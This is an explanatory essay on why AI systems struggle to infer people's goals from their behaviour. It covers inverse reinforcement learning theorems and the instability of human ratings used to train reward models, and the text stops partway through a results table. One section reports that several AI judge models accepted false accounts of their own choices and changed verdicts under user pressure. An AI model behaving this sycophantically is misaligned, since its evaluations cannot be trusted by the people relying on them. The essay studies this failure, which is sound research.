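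| Bad planning | Cake gives 5 and salad gives 2. | She picks the larger reward, but each morning she expects cake to give her only 1 that night. | Stop buying salad |
| Changing wants | In the morning, preparing salad gives 1. At night, eating cake gives 1. Everything else gives 0. | She picks the larger immediate reward. | Buy both |

In the weak-will row, her preference changes between morning and dinner. In the morning, dinner is one half-day away and the next morning is two, so salad is worth 1/2 + 7/3 ≈ 2.8 to her and cake is worth 5/2 = 2.5. At dinner, salad is worth 1 + 7/2 = 4.5 and cake is worth 5, so she eats the cake, although salad would give her 8 in total.

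Keeping cake out of the house would help her if she is weak-willed, but if she plans badly, it would take away what she most wants.

### Every goal fits some planner

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that this problem is general. They describe a person as a pair (p, R). R is her reward function, which gives every action in every situation a number between −1 and 1, and p is her planner, which turns a reward function into a policy. Her policy, π, lists what she does in each situation, and a pair is compatible with it if p(R) = π. They assume the observer already knows the whole policy, including what she would do in situations that never arise, so watching her for longer can't help.

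Suppose R rewards only playing the tuba, and p is the planner that outputs π whatever reward function it is given. Then p(R) = π, so the record of dinners fits a woman who wants only to play the tuba and is very bad at pursuing that goal. The same construction works for every reward function and every policy.

A cleverer test would not settle the matter, because the policy already includes what the woman would do in it. If she asked a neighbour to lock the cake away, for example, weak will would look more likely, but a more elaborate version of bad planning also predicts this. In that version, she wants the cake, and her poor forecasts lead her to have it locked up.

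The ambiguity matters because a system that acts on the wrong reward function can do serious harm. Regret is the difference between the reward a person could have had and the reward she gets. Let M be the largest regret possible under any policy and any reward function. Tom Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017 that whatever policy a system follows, some reward function gives it a regret of at least M/2. Suppose the worst case M occurs when a system follows policy π′ and the true reward function is R′. If we add any other policy π's regret under R′ to its regret under −R′, the rewards π earns under the two functions cancel out and the sum is at least M, so one of the two regrets must be at least M/2.

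For a single dinner, suppose one dish gives 1 and the other gives −1, so that M is 2. A program that always serves salad risks the full regret of 2. If it tosses a coin, its expected regret is 1 whichever dish she wants, and it can't do better without knowing more about her.

One NIPS 2018 reviewer pointed out that this part of the paper's argument was hardly new, and thought the important contribution was the next step, about simplicity.

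### Why the simplest explanation may be wrong

Scientists often face several theories that fit the same data, and they usually prefer the simplest. The tuba explanation seems needlessly odd, so a preference for simplicity might be expected to remove it. Armstrong and Mindermann show that it leaves explanations that are just as bad. They measure complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of the pair, known as Kolmogorov complexity, and construct three "degenerate" pairs:

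- **(p_π, 0):** She wants nothing, and her planner outputs her actual behaviour whatever she wants.
- **(p_g, R_π):** Whatever she does has reward 1 and everything else has reward 0. Her planner is greedy, meaning that it picks the largest immediate reward, so she is perfectly rational at every moment.
- **(−p_g, −R_π):** Whatever she does has reward −1 and everything else has reward 0. Her planner always picks the smallest immediate reward, so she constantly does what she least wants.

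The explanation in the table's changing-wants row is the greedy pair. It sounds sensible when applied to one woman's dinners, but the same method would imply that a chess player wanted to make every one of his blunders.

Suppose the shortest program for the woman's policy has a million bits, and the instruction "apply this planner to this reward function" takes 100 bits. Adding that instruction to any compatible pair gives a program for the policy, so the pair must have at least 999,900 bits. If turning the policy into a degenerate pair takes another 100 bits, that pair has at most 1,000,100 bits. No compatible pair can be more than 200 bits shorter, so the degenerate pairs are about as simple as an explanation of her behaviour can be.

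Preferring simpler explanations also doesn't distinguish a sensible explanation from its opposite. Let −p be the planner that does with R what p does with −R. Then −p(−R) = p(R) = π, so if (p, R) fits the behaviour, so does (−p, −R), which is only two minus signs longer. Reversing the weak-will explanation gives the woman rewards of −5 for cake and −8 for salad. If going without food counts as 0, a program that accepted this explanation would give her neither.

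Some of these claims are theorems and others are not.

| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| Every reward function fits every policy under some planner | Proved |
| Any policy risks at least half the maximum regret | Proved by Everitt and colleagues |
| The degenerate pairs are among the simplest compatible pairs | Proved for "reasonable" programming languages |
| A pair and its reverse are about equally complex | Proved for "reasonable" programming languages |
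| The pair that people would find sensible is more complex than the degenerate ones | Conjecture with informal arguments |

A language is reasonable in this sense if the steps that build these pairs, such as adding a minus sign or searching for the largest reward, add at most a small number of bits. Ordinary programming languages seem to qualify. Someone could design a language in which the single digit 0 stands for the sensible pair, making that pair the simplest of all, but they would have to already know which pair is sensible.

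The referee objected that the constant might be large, which would make "among the simplest" a weak claim. Even a small constant can matter, because under the usual simplicity prior each extra bit halves an explanation's probability, so ten bits shift the odds by about a thousand to one. But "pick the largest" and "pick the smallest" are about equally long in most languages, so there is no obvious reason to expect the explanation with the woman's real goals to be shorter than the one with those goals reversed.

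Armstrong and Mindermann support the conjecture by arguing that a sensible pair must contain a lot of information that isn't in the policy. It has to specify how much of each choice is bias, for example why an arbitrary number affects the price people offer for chocolates more than the price they offer for wine. People also disagree about what is rational. They gave different answers when Slovic and Tversky asked them about Allais's puzzle in 1974, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. This makes the conjecture plausible, but the main conclusion doesn't depend on it, because even if the sensible pair were the simplest, its reverse would be almost as simple.

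Changing the measure of simplicity doesn't help much. In the paper's appendices, Armstrong and Mindermann consider counting a program's running time as well as its length, but the pair in which she wants nothing runs about as fast as the policy. Others suggest requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex. This excludes the three degenerate pairs, but not a mixture in which she wants nothing on weekdays and is perfectly rational at weekends.

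The LessWrong post *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* compares these explanations with a theory that invisible angels push every particle exactly as general relativity predicts. No observation could favour either theory over the other, and a physicist could use either for the same calculations. Similarly, the woman's behaviour is enough to predict what she will do. Inverse reinforcement learning can succeed at prediction, and *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of self-driving cars that predict how vehicles will move. The choice between explanations matters when a program has to do something for her.

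### Assuming a particular bias

Since behaviour and simplicity aren't enough, an observer has to add a normative assumption. An early approach was to specify the person's bias in advance. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, wrote a program that assumes people may have false beliefs and may discount delayed rewards by the formula 1 / (1 + kd), where d is the delay and k is the strength of the discounting. (The weak-will row uses this formula with k = 1.)

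In their example, Alice sets out for a vegetarian café by the shortest route, passes a doughnut shop and goes in. Beth takes a longer route that avoids the shop. A standard program would treat Alice's path as noise, because she could have gone to a closer shop if she had wanted doughnuts. The new program can infer that Alice wanted to eat at the café and didn't foresee the temptation, and that Beth did foresee it. Given someone who chose doughnuts twice and the café once, the program assigned a probability of 0.59 to her preferring the café. A program that didn't model the bias inferred that she preferred doughnuts.

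A probability of 0.59 is not much better than a guess, and it depends on the probability of random errors that the program started with. Evans and colleagues also asked 120 people to explain routes like these, and the participants rated temptation as the best explanation. But they had already seen the same character go to the café twice, so they had good reason to think she liked it.

The normative assumption here is that a person's goals are her rewards before discounting, so giving extra weight to sooner rewards counts as a mistake. Someone who sincerely thinks tonight matters more than tomorrow would make the same choices, and the program would classify her outlook as a bias.

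A person's bias can even make her goals easier to infer, if the observer assumes the right bias. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) gives an example where two prizes lie near a hole. A rational person keeps away from the hole whichever prize she values more, so her path doesn't show which one she prefers. An over-optimistic person heads for the prize she values more.

*Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) finds a similar advantage in hard decisions. Suppose a doctor treats patients whenever the chance that they are ill exceeds 20%. If she decides well, she must think that missing an illness is four times as bad as treating a healthy person. An observer can find this threshold only by watching her decide uncertain cases, since almost any doctor would treat a patient who is certainly ill. The paper shows that an observer can sometimes identify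 the exact trade-off even if she decides imperfectly. However, the method has to assume some limit on how she errs, because otherwise the observer couldn't rule out that she might be trying to miss illnesses and failing.

### Learning the bias from data

Researchers can also try to learn the planner instead of specifying it. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference*, trained a neural network to imitate how a simulated person plans, including the person's errors. This led to better inferences than assuming the wrong bias. But the network was only an approximate planner, and using it instead of an exact one reduced accuracy far more than learning the bias improved it. Shah and colleagues concluded that, for the foreseeable future, systems would need to combine learning with some prior knowledge of human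 biases.

An observer can infer the planner from data if they know what the person wants in some of the tasks. Researchers could pay the woman to play a game and see how she handles delayed prizes, assuming that she is trying to win. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) extends this idea by training a model to predict reward directly from behaviour, without inferring the planner. The model learns from examples where researchers know the reward or can label it.

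This method needs two normative assumptions. Someone has to be right about what people want in the training tasks, and people must make the same kinds of error elsewhere. The woman may be patient with coins in a game and impatient with cake. If so, someone using a model trained on the game would conclude that she simply prefers cake.

Most of this work also assumes that a person behaves the same way throughout. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) drops this assumption and tries to infer the reward function of someone who is still learning. This is more realistic for a new cook or driver, whose early choices may be poor evidence of their goals. The method must instead assume something about how people improve, so it still depends on a view of what counts as improvement.

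### Asking other people, the brain or the woman herself

People often agree when they judge each other's goals and mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that their theorem applies to human observers too, so people who agree must share normative assumptions that they didn't learn from behaviour alone. A program could learn these assumptions from people's judgements. If most people who hear about the salad say the woman is weak-willed, the program would keep cake out of the house.

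This assumes that the majority view of other people's mistakes is correct. The assumption works well in easy cases. One commenter on the LessWrong post imagines a program that sees people enjoy heroin once they have tried it, and infers that not trying it was their mistake. Almost everyone would reject that inference. But a 1984 study by Joan Miller found that Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, so judgements of less obvious cases may depend on who is asked.

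The theorem covers only what a person does, so evidence about the brain falls outside it. Armstrong and Mindermann use a poker game to illustrate how opposite goals can lead to the same action. Alice has a strong hand that Bob can beat only with one unlikely pair of cards, but he is betting very confidently. Alice calls. She may want his money and infer from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter him by losing and infer from his confidence that she will lose.

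If Alice were a program, an observer could read her code to see whether she estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above a half, or estimates it from Bob's manner and calls if it is below a half. But the observer would have to trust that a variable named "chance of winning" represents that chance. Brains have no labels, so a neuroscientist would have to decide which activity represents a goal and which represents an urge that interferes with it. For the woman at dinner, a scan might show a strong response to cake and an effort to resist it, but it wouldn't show which of the two to count as what she wants.

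She could also tell the program what she wants. In the theorem, speech is part of behaviour, so a planner that makes her eat cake against her wishes could also make her lie about them. To treat her words as evidence, the program must assume that what she says, in some specified conditions, is what she wants. People make this modest assumption in most conversations. But people are often wrong about why they choose things, and she may ask for salad at eight in the morning and cake at eight at night. The program would then need a further assumption about which request has priority.

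Behaviour is even harder to interpret when the program itself influences it. Suppose the program sends her pictures of cake every evening and she starts to eat more. She may have new wants and be satisfying them, or her wants may be the same and the pictures may have overridden them. Armstrong and Mindermann suggest defining overriding in terms of regret, so that a system overrides a person's reward function if it puts her in situations where she does badly by that function. The definition is useful, but an observer can apply it only after deciding what her reward function is.

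### When the model of the person is slightly wrong

Any assumption about a person's planner will be at least a little wrong, and researchers disagree about how much this matters. Skalse and Abate (2022) compared the standard models in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. If an observer assumes that the person always acts optimally, any departure from this can make the observer wrong about which behaviour is best for her. An observer who instead uses the noisily rational model will identify the best actions correctly as long as the person is more likely to take them than any others. This guarantee doesn't cover the woman under the weak-will explanation, since she takes the worse option every night.

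In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), the same researchers measured how large the errors can be. Their scale runs from 0, when two reward functions rank all policies in the same order, to 1, when they rank them in opposite orders. They proved that under the usual noisily rational models, two almost identical policies can come from reward functions that are almost as far apart as possible.

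For example, if β is one and the woman values salad 0.01 above cake, she chooses salad 50.25% of the time, compared with 49.75% if she values cake 0.01 above salad. An error of half a percentage point in the model can therefore reverse the preference inferred from her choices. That matters little if she hardly cares which she eats. But she would produce the same percentages if she cared a hundred times as much and made far more random errors, and then the reversal would matter much more.

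Small errors in estimating how much a person discounts the future can also have large effects. Suppose the observer thinks she values a reward tomorrow at 0.91 of the same reward today, when the true figure is 0.90. He could add a reward of 91 for going into debt and a penalty of 100 for repaying it a day later to her reward function without changing the behaviour it predicts, because 91 − 0.91 × 100 = 0. But by the true figure, each loan would be worth 91 − 0.90 × 100 = 1. If the amounts were a million times larger, each loan would be worth a million, and a program maximising the inferred reward would keep her permanently in debt.

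Skalse and Abate suggest that it might help if the observer excluded such odd reward functions in advance, provided the true one isn't excluded too. A wrong value of β does no harm in their analysis, because it changes the scale of the rewards but not how they rank policies.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more optimistic. They also prove that a tiny error in the model can cause a huge error in the inferred reward, but their proof alters the person's behaviour at exactly the actions that the observer happened to record. Real biases are unlikely to be so inconvenient. Under a condition called log-concavity, they prove that

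expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × error in the model of the person

where c is a positive constant. Halving the error in the model then halves the limit on the error in the reward. Roughly, the condition requires that an action which becomes less attractive as a reward changes doesn't become attractive again as the change continues. If someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate better should never turn her towards vanilla. This sounds natural, but Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation task where it fails.

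The researchers tested their view with a video game in which the player lands a spacecraft on a pad, and a program has to infer where the pad is. The ten players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways, so an observer who assumed they were good pilots would tend to put the pad in the wrong place. The program's inferences became steadily more accurate as the researchers made its model of the pilot more like the real players.

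Skalse and Abate object that Hong and colleagues assume only one reward function fits the data best, which is rarely true, and that they don't establish when log-concavity holds. The experiment also makes the problem unusually easy, because the program is given that the players want to land on the pad and has to find only one number. Better models of people seem to help when the kind of goal is already clear. The woman's dinners are harder because the program isn't given what kind of goal she has.

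More recent work has clarified the conditions for success but has not removed them. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes a 2026 result that an observer can recover the exact reward function if he knows one policy whose expected reward is zero in every situation. For example, it would be enough to know that doing nothing always has zero reward for the woman, provided the model of how she decides is also correct. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) offers a simpler way to calculate a reward function, but notes that if the model of behaviour is wrong, the result may not be the one the person actually has.

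*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) takes a more cautious approach to AI agents. It starts from the premise that many models of how an agent sees the world fit its behaviour, and examines what the agent might do in a new environment under any of them. A shopping program could likewise act only where the remaining explanations agree. All the explanations in the table imply that cake is better than no dinner, so the program could at least make sure there is something to eat. But to exclude the explanation that she would rather go hungry, it still has to assume that she isn't pursuing the reverse of her goals.

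### Outcomes the person has never judged

Even an observer with the right planner would see only a small part of what a person cares about. De Font-Reaulx calls this the value generalization problem. For example, he would hate to find a scorpion in his bedroom, but he has never been in a situation where his behaviour would show it. A music program can fill such gaps by comparing a listener with millions of others. This method works poorly for highly personal situations, and not at all for new technologies or disasters that nobody has experienced. The problem grows as AI systems become able to affect more of the world.

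De Font-Reaulx's solution is to infer values from other values. He has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin, but is confident that the cousin doesn't want a scorpion in his bedroom either, because he presumably wants to stay healthy. In general, the value of an outcome is whatever it is worth in itself plus the difference that the person expects it to make to other things she values. Suppose Miriam thinks a vaccination would cut her risk of flu from 10% to 4%, and having flu is worth −100 to her. If she doesn't care about vaccination for its own sake, its value to her is

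(0.04 × −100) − (0.10 × −100) = 6

If she learned that she was already immune, the injection's value to her would fall to zero. A program that had inferred from her getting the injection that she likes injections would not account for this, and might offer her another.

This improves on a list of rewards because it records why Miriam wants something. It can also explain mistakes. If Ben takes a can of anchovies off the shelf and the program has recorded that he hates them, it can infer that he was looking for tuna. But the program needs some of his values to start from, and the theorem still applies to those. The formula works equally well with every sign reversed, which would describe a Miriam who wants flu and always acts against her wishes.

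Errors in the starting values also spread to the values inferred from them. If the shopping program infers that the woman wants salad for her health, it can work out that she would value vegetable soup, a walk after dinner and perhaps a gym membership, though she has never shown any interest in them. If it infers instead that she wants cake and plans badly, the same reasoning will lead it to buy ice cream.

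## How stable the human judgements used in AI training are

Suppose a company pays a woman to compare chatbot answers. In most of her pairs, answer A is brief and answer B is detailed. She picks A 80% of the time in the evening, when she is tired, and 30% of the time in the morning. The company doesn't record the hour and trains its reward model on all her choices together. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, A's lead in score is the natural logarithm of its odds of winning.

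| Share of her ratings made in the evening | How often A wins | A's fitted lead |
|---|---|---|
| All | 80% | 1.39 |
| Half | 55% | 0.20 |
| One fifth | 40% | −0.41 |
| None | 30% | −0.85 |

If the company moves her from an even mix of shifts to mostly mornings, the reward model will learn to favour detailed answers instead of brief ones, although she hasn't changed. Collecting more ratings wouldn't help, because it would only give a more precise estimate of a number that depends on her rota.

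She would also seem unreliable if the company showed her the same pair twice. Her two answers would match 68% of the time if both came from evenings (0.8² + 0.2²), 58% if both came from mornings, and only 38% if one came from each. A company that repeated pairs only within a shift would conclude that she was rather noisy and miss the effect of the time of day.

### Choosing between kidney patients

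In *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), Keswani, Cousins and colleagues measured how often people change their answers to the same moral question. Participants judged which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney. They saw eight features of each patient, including years on the waiting list, number of dependent children and past violent crimes. They judged 60 pairs per session, in up to five sessions over up to two weeks. Six of the pairs appeared twice in every session, with the patients' sides and the order of the features shuffled to make the repeats harder to recognise.

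On average, people departed from their own usual answer between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the pair. If someone departs from her usual answer 20% of the time, two of her answers picked at random will differ about a third of the time (2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32). Someone who tossed a coin for each of six to ten repetitions would depart from her usual answer about 34% to 38% of the time on average, rather than 50%, because whichever answer came up more often would count as her usual one.

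People changed their answers least often when seven of the eight features favoured the same patient. They changed them more often on pairs they found hard, and people who weighed many features changed their answers more than people who weighed few. Keswani and colleagues take this as evidence that the changes aren't just random noise. But a simple noise model predicts a similar pattern, since random errors more often change a choice between two patients whom the person ranks almost equally.

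Their evidence on timing better separates change from noise. For each person, the researchers fitted a separate statistical model to each session's answers and compared the models' predictions. Random error would make sessions differ, but not more so when they were further apart. The predictions did match slightly less for sessions further apart (a rank correlation of −0.12), so some people probably changed how they decided, though the effect was small.

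The researchers then tested how well AI models could predict people's choices. They compared the 147 participants whose answers and fitted models were both relatively stable with the 153 for whom both were relatively unstable. Neural networks trained on each person's own answers had error rates about 16 percentage points higher for the unstable group. For a version of GPT-2, an early language model, trained on everybody's answers, the gap was about 5 points, but it did worse than the personal models for every group.

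Some of this gap is unavoidable, because even a program that had learned a person's usual answers perfectly would mispredict her whenever she departed from them. The extra errors therefore don't show that the program had learned the wrong preferences. But constant noise doesn't as easily explain why predictions for the unstable group got significantly worse as people answered more questions after the training session. This happened for three of the four sessions that the researchers used for training.

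Participants with stable answers tended to rely more on their most important feature as the sessions went on. They may have been getting tired or working out what mattered to them. The explanation would affect whether an AI system should follow their earlier or later answers, but it can't be determined from their choices alone, so Keswani and colleagues recommend also asking people for their reasons.

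The participants were laypeople making hypothetical decisions over days rather than months. Of the 1,227 who passed every attention check, only 404 completed at least three sessions and entered the analysis. These 404 may have been more careful than the rest, so the study may underestimate how often people change their answers.

### Judging the same AI answers again

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) tested repeated judgements in a setting closer to AI training. Participants compared pairs of answers to questions from their own ChatGPT history. One answer in each pair drew on personal information about them. Three days later, ten of the participants judged 75 of the pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They favoured the same answer 68% of the time. This rose to 74% when they had first called one answer much better and fell to 59% when they had called it slightly better.

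With only 75 comparisons, the true overall figure could easily be anywhere from 57% to 79%, and the difference between strong and slight preferences could be due to chance. Participants could also answer "about the same", so some changes may not have been reversals. Even so, participants were judging answers to their own questions, which should have made it easier to know what they wanted.

The researchers dealt with the problem by training and testing their reward model only on strong preferences. The model correctly predicted people's choices in 73% of these clearer cases, but that is little evidence of how it would do on close ones.

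Raters were much steadier in another study, *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026). They rated how alike the two AI responses in each pair were on a five-point scale, and saw some pairs again after a long delay, in the opposite order. Every repeated rating was within one point of the original, whereas two random ratings would be that close only about half the time. However, people may find it easier to judge consistently how alike two responses are than which is better. Different raters also agreed only moderately with each other, with a correlation of 0.45 for similarity of meaning.

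### Answers with no opinion behind them

Someone who changes her answer may have changed her mind, or she may never have had an opinion. The political scientist Philip Converse raised the second possibility in 1964, using interviews with the same Americans in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On some issues, people's answers in one interview poorly predicted their answers in the next. If people had been gradually changing their minds, answers four years apart should have matched less well than answers two years apart, but on one such issue both pairs matched about equally well. Converse concluded that many people were expressing "non-attitudes", answers with no real opinion behind them. In 1975 Christopher Achen objected that vague questions could produce the same pattern among people with real opinions.

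In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that AI developers often collect non-attitudes too. They sort ratings into four kinds, with examples from PRISM, a dataset in which people from many countries scored chatbot answers out of 100.

| Kind of rating | One person's scores for the same reply | What to do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | A friendly reply to "Hello": 10, 50 and 100 | Drop it or give it less weight |
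| Constructed preference | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model: 87 and 54 | Ask a better question and interpret the answer with caution |
| Measurement artefact | A reply that only repeats the user's words: 47 and 1 | Fix the task or screen the raters |
| Genuine preference, still unsettled | A reply agreeing that nobody who leads an insurrection can be a good person: 63 and 85 | Use it for training |

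These distinctions are useful because the problems need different remedies, and a general allowance for noise would treat them alike. Reading more carefully will stop a rater from giving 47 to a reply that says nothing, but it won't give her an opinion about a greeting.

The scores alone don't show which kind of rating each one is. Ghafouri and colleagues decided this partly by asking whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content. They judged that nobody could have one about greetings and thanks, so they classified all 18 inconsistent ratings of such content as non-attitudes. But people may have good reasons to score a greeting differently on different occasions. At the start of a PRISM conversation, people rated up to four answers shown together, so a plain greeting could look better beside worse replies.

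Ghafouri and colleagues started with 136 pairs of ratings in which the same person had scored replies to near-identical prompts at least 15 points apart. They kept only the 44 pairs with exactly the same prompt, reply and AI model. They classified 25 of these as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artefacts and one as a genuine preference. Because they selected only inconsistent ratings, the 25 non-attitudes are 57% of the inconsistent cases, not of all ratings. They acknowledge that they can't estimate how common non-attitudes are.

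The same selection steps cast doubt on their original count of inconsistencies. The 136 pairs were 20% of the 683 they considered, but requiring the replies to be identical too removed 70 of the remaining 135. About half of the apparent inconsistencies were therefore scores for different replies, which a person might reasonably rate differently.

They also report that the typical PRISM rater gave conflicting scores on 56% of similar pairs. That figure seems to come from a much larger pool of about 44,000 pairs with similar prompts, where the same problem is probably worse.

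### The harm verdicts that change after filtering

Ghafouri and colleagues also studied PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of requests to an AI system from 0 to 100. They picked three pairs of requests that they judged to differ only in wording. A person's two ratings were within 15 points of each other in 71% of cases and more than 30 points apart in 17%.

Raters rarely gave very different ratings to two harmless questions about executives at Goldman Sachs (5%), but did so more often for two requests to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems (24%). One person rated one reactor request 100 and the other 0. A single researcher decided which requests were equivalent, and some raters may have thought one wording sounded more like sabotage, but a difference of 100 points is still hard to justify.

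Their most striking claim is that removing the most inconsistent raters reverses the majority verdict on whether a request is harmful for 18.6% of prompts. For this analysis they didn't measure inconsistency with repeated or reworded requests. They grouped the requests into themes, such as privacy, and calculated a ratio for each rater and theme:

inconsistency = variance of her ratings within the theme / variance expected from the same number of her ratings drawn at random

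A ratio near zero means the rater gave similar ratings to everything in the theme. A ratio near one means her ratings within the theme varied as much as her ratings in general. Raters with below-median ratios rated harm about 13 points higher on average, and Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency biases the data towards leniency.

But severe raters may look consistent because their ratings are near the top of the scale. On a test that counts differences of 15 points or more, a rater who scored everything between 90 and 100 would look perfectly consistent. The ratio avoids this extreme case, because the rater's scores would vary little both within a theme and overall, giving a ratio near one, but it doesn't avoid milder cases.

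Suppose two people each rate four requests about violence and four about money. Both rate the money requests 20, 40, 60 and 80. The first person rates all four violent requests 100, and the second rates them 40, 60, 80 and 100. Dividing the variance within each topic by the variance of all eight ratings gives the first person ratios of 0 for violence and 0.67 for money, and the second person 0.97 for both. The first person looks far more consistent, and her average rating is 15 points higher. Yet both might repeat today's ratings exactly tomorrow, and the second has only distinguished between more and less harmful requests.

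Another result in the paper suggests this concern is real. In a statistical model of the ratios, differences between themes accounted for more than four times as much variance as differences between raters (0.036 against 0.008). Most careful raters would have a high ratio on a theme that mixes mild and serious requests.

The figure of 18.6% is also doubtful. To get it, Ghafouri and colleagues repeatedly drew five raters for each prompt and took the majority verdict. Drawing only from the more consistent half of the raters changed 17 verdicts compared with drawing from everyone, and drawing only from the less consistent half changed 11. The first comparison is the one that matches the claim about filtering, and 17 of the 150 prompts in PluriHarms is about 11%. The two comparisons together give 28 changes, or 18.7%, so the published figure may have combined them.

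Some verdicts would also change if the researchers dropped half of the raters at random, especially since PluriHarms was designed to include many requests that people disagree about. The paper doesn't report how many would change. A changed verdict also doesn't show that the new one is better, and Ghafouri and colleagues say it is still an open question whether this kind of filtering improves a reward model.

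### Swapping the answer a rater chose

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) adapted the choice blindness experiments with faces to the rating of AI answers. Fifty online workers each compared 20 pairs of answers and clicked the better one in each pair. After ten of these choices, they saw an answer on a new page, were told they had selected it, and were asked why it was better. In four of these ten cases, it was the answer they had rejected. Workers mentioned that something was wrong in only 18 of their 200 explanations for swapped answers, so 91% of the swaps went unreported.

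The workers clicked before the swap, so the recorded choice was still their own, and ordinary rating tasks contain no swaps. The result therefore doesn't mean that 91% of rating data is wrong. Wu argues that people who notice a swap but don't object produce the same corrupted training signal as people who don't notice. That would be true only if the company replaced the original click with whatever appeared on the next page.

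The experiment shows that raters don't monitor their choices closely, and that asking them to explain a choice is a poor way to check it. But the explanations suggest that many people remembered more than they reported.

| What the explanation described | Share of the 200 swaps |
|---|---|
| An explicit objection that this was not the chosen answer | 9% |
| The answer the worker had originally chosen | 34.5% |
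| The swapped answer on the screen | 21% |
| Nothing specific to either answer | 35.5% |

Wu used AI models to sort the explanations and then checked the results by hand. More of the explanations fitted the answer participants had originally chosen than the one swapped in. The page hid the original answer, so participants had to remember an unfamiliar text to spot the swap. They would probably spot more swaps on a rating site that kept both answers in view.

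Wu's participants agreed with the existing labels for these pairs only 56% of the time, when tossing a coin would give 50%. This is more worrying for the labels themselves. The pairs came from a widely used Anthropic dataset of conversations, and many may have been hard to choose between. The figure measures disagreement between different people, but the experiment doesn't measure how stable each person's preferences were, because Wu didn't ask anyone to judge the same pair twice.

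### Whether AI judges are steadier

Developers who distrust human raters can use AI models as judges, so Wu tested fifteen models. Each model compared two answers and explained its choice. Wu then replied as if the model had chosen the other answer and asked it to elaborate. Nine models accepted the false account at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six accepted it between 4% and 33% of the time.

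The models had an easier task than the human raters because they could look up their original choice in the conversation. When Wu had them state their first choice without any reasons, four models accepted the false account significantly more often. DeepSeek-R1's rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%, but this wasn't typical, as six models still caught almost every false account.

The models did much worse under open pressure. In a separate test, Wu described the model's choice correctly but told it that the other answer was much better and that it should reconsider. Half of the thirteen models with usable results gave in at least 91% of the time. This tendency to go along with the user, which researchers call sycophancy, would be a serious flaw in a judge that discusses its verdicts with people. But many automated systems just submit a pair of answers and record the result, so for those it would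 be more useful to test whether the judge changes its verdict when the answers switch places or the instructions change slightly. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

### How much wrong labels matter

Wu then tested how a reward model is affected when many of its labels are wrong. The experiment used reward models of two sizes and about 160,000 comparisons from the same Anthropic dataset, with a chosen share of the labels reversed at random. Reversing 16% of the labels halved the smaller model's average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected answers, while the larger model's gap halved at 33%. The smaller model's accuracy on new comparisons fell by only 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels reversed, and by 4.5 points with 30%.

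The Bradley-Terry formula predicts much of this pattern, which Wu takes to mean that the usual accuracy test conceals the damage. Suppose people prefer one answer 80% of the time and 30% of the labels are then reversed at random. The answer now wins 62% of the time (0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3), and its lead in reward falls from 1.39 to 0.49. It is still ahead, so accuracy should not fall much. Random errors don't reverse the ranking until more than half of the labels are wrong. A smaller lead can still do harm, because RLHF weighs the reward against a penalty for moving away from the original model.

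Wu tested the effect on a model's output by having each reward model pick the best of up to 64 answers, then scoring the picks with a reward model trained on the unaltered labels. The picks got worse as Wu reversed more labels, and with 50% reversed they were no better than random, because the labels then contain no information. Even so, the smaller reward model trained on those labels tended to score longer answers higher (a rank correlation of 0.39), so training on uninformative labels can still produce a model with a systematic preference.

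Errors do more harm when they lean in one direction. Wu found that reversing the 30% of answer pairs with the closest scores nearly destroyed the reward signal, while reversing the 30% with the widest gaps left it largely intact. This test exaggerates the harm that undecided raters would do, since someone who can't choose between two answers would get the pair "wrong" about half the time, not every time. It better represents a rater who always favours brief answers in the evening, because her choices on close pairs would mostly lean the same way.

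### Whether filtering improves the trained model

Defenders of current practice can point out that most repeated judgements agree, particularly when one option is clearly better. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that many comparisons used in RLHF involve clear differences in quality and probably reflect stable preferences. If the remaining errors are random, averaging many ratings will remove most of their effect.

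Researchers have also developed methods that allow for error better than the basic formula does. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) estimates how reliable each rater is and gives less weight to unreliable ones. It reports better results, but only on models with up to 8 billion parameters, and few public datasets have several ratings per item. *Two Minds Better Than One* (2025) trains two reward models side by side, each of which filters out doubtful comparisons for the other.

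Such methods work best when the errors are separate from the preferences. If a method judges reliability by agreement with other raters, it will give less weight to someone with a steady minority opinion than to someone who changes her mind whenever the majority does. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) calls it an open challenge to learn from data in which the errors depend on the particular item.

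The best evidence that cleaning preference data can help comes from *Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025), which compared 13 cleaning methods. Yeh and Li trained the language model Llama 3 8B on four preference datasets, before and after cleaning, and scored its answers with a separate reward model. These are some of the average scores, where higher is better.

| Treatment of the data | Anthropic-HH | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
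|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cleaning | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
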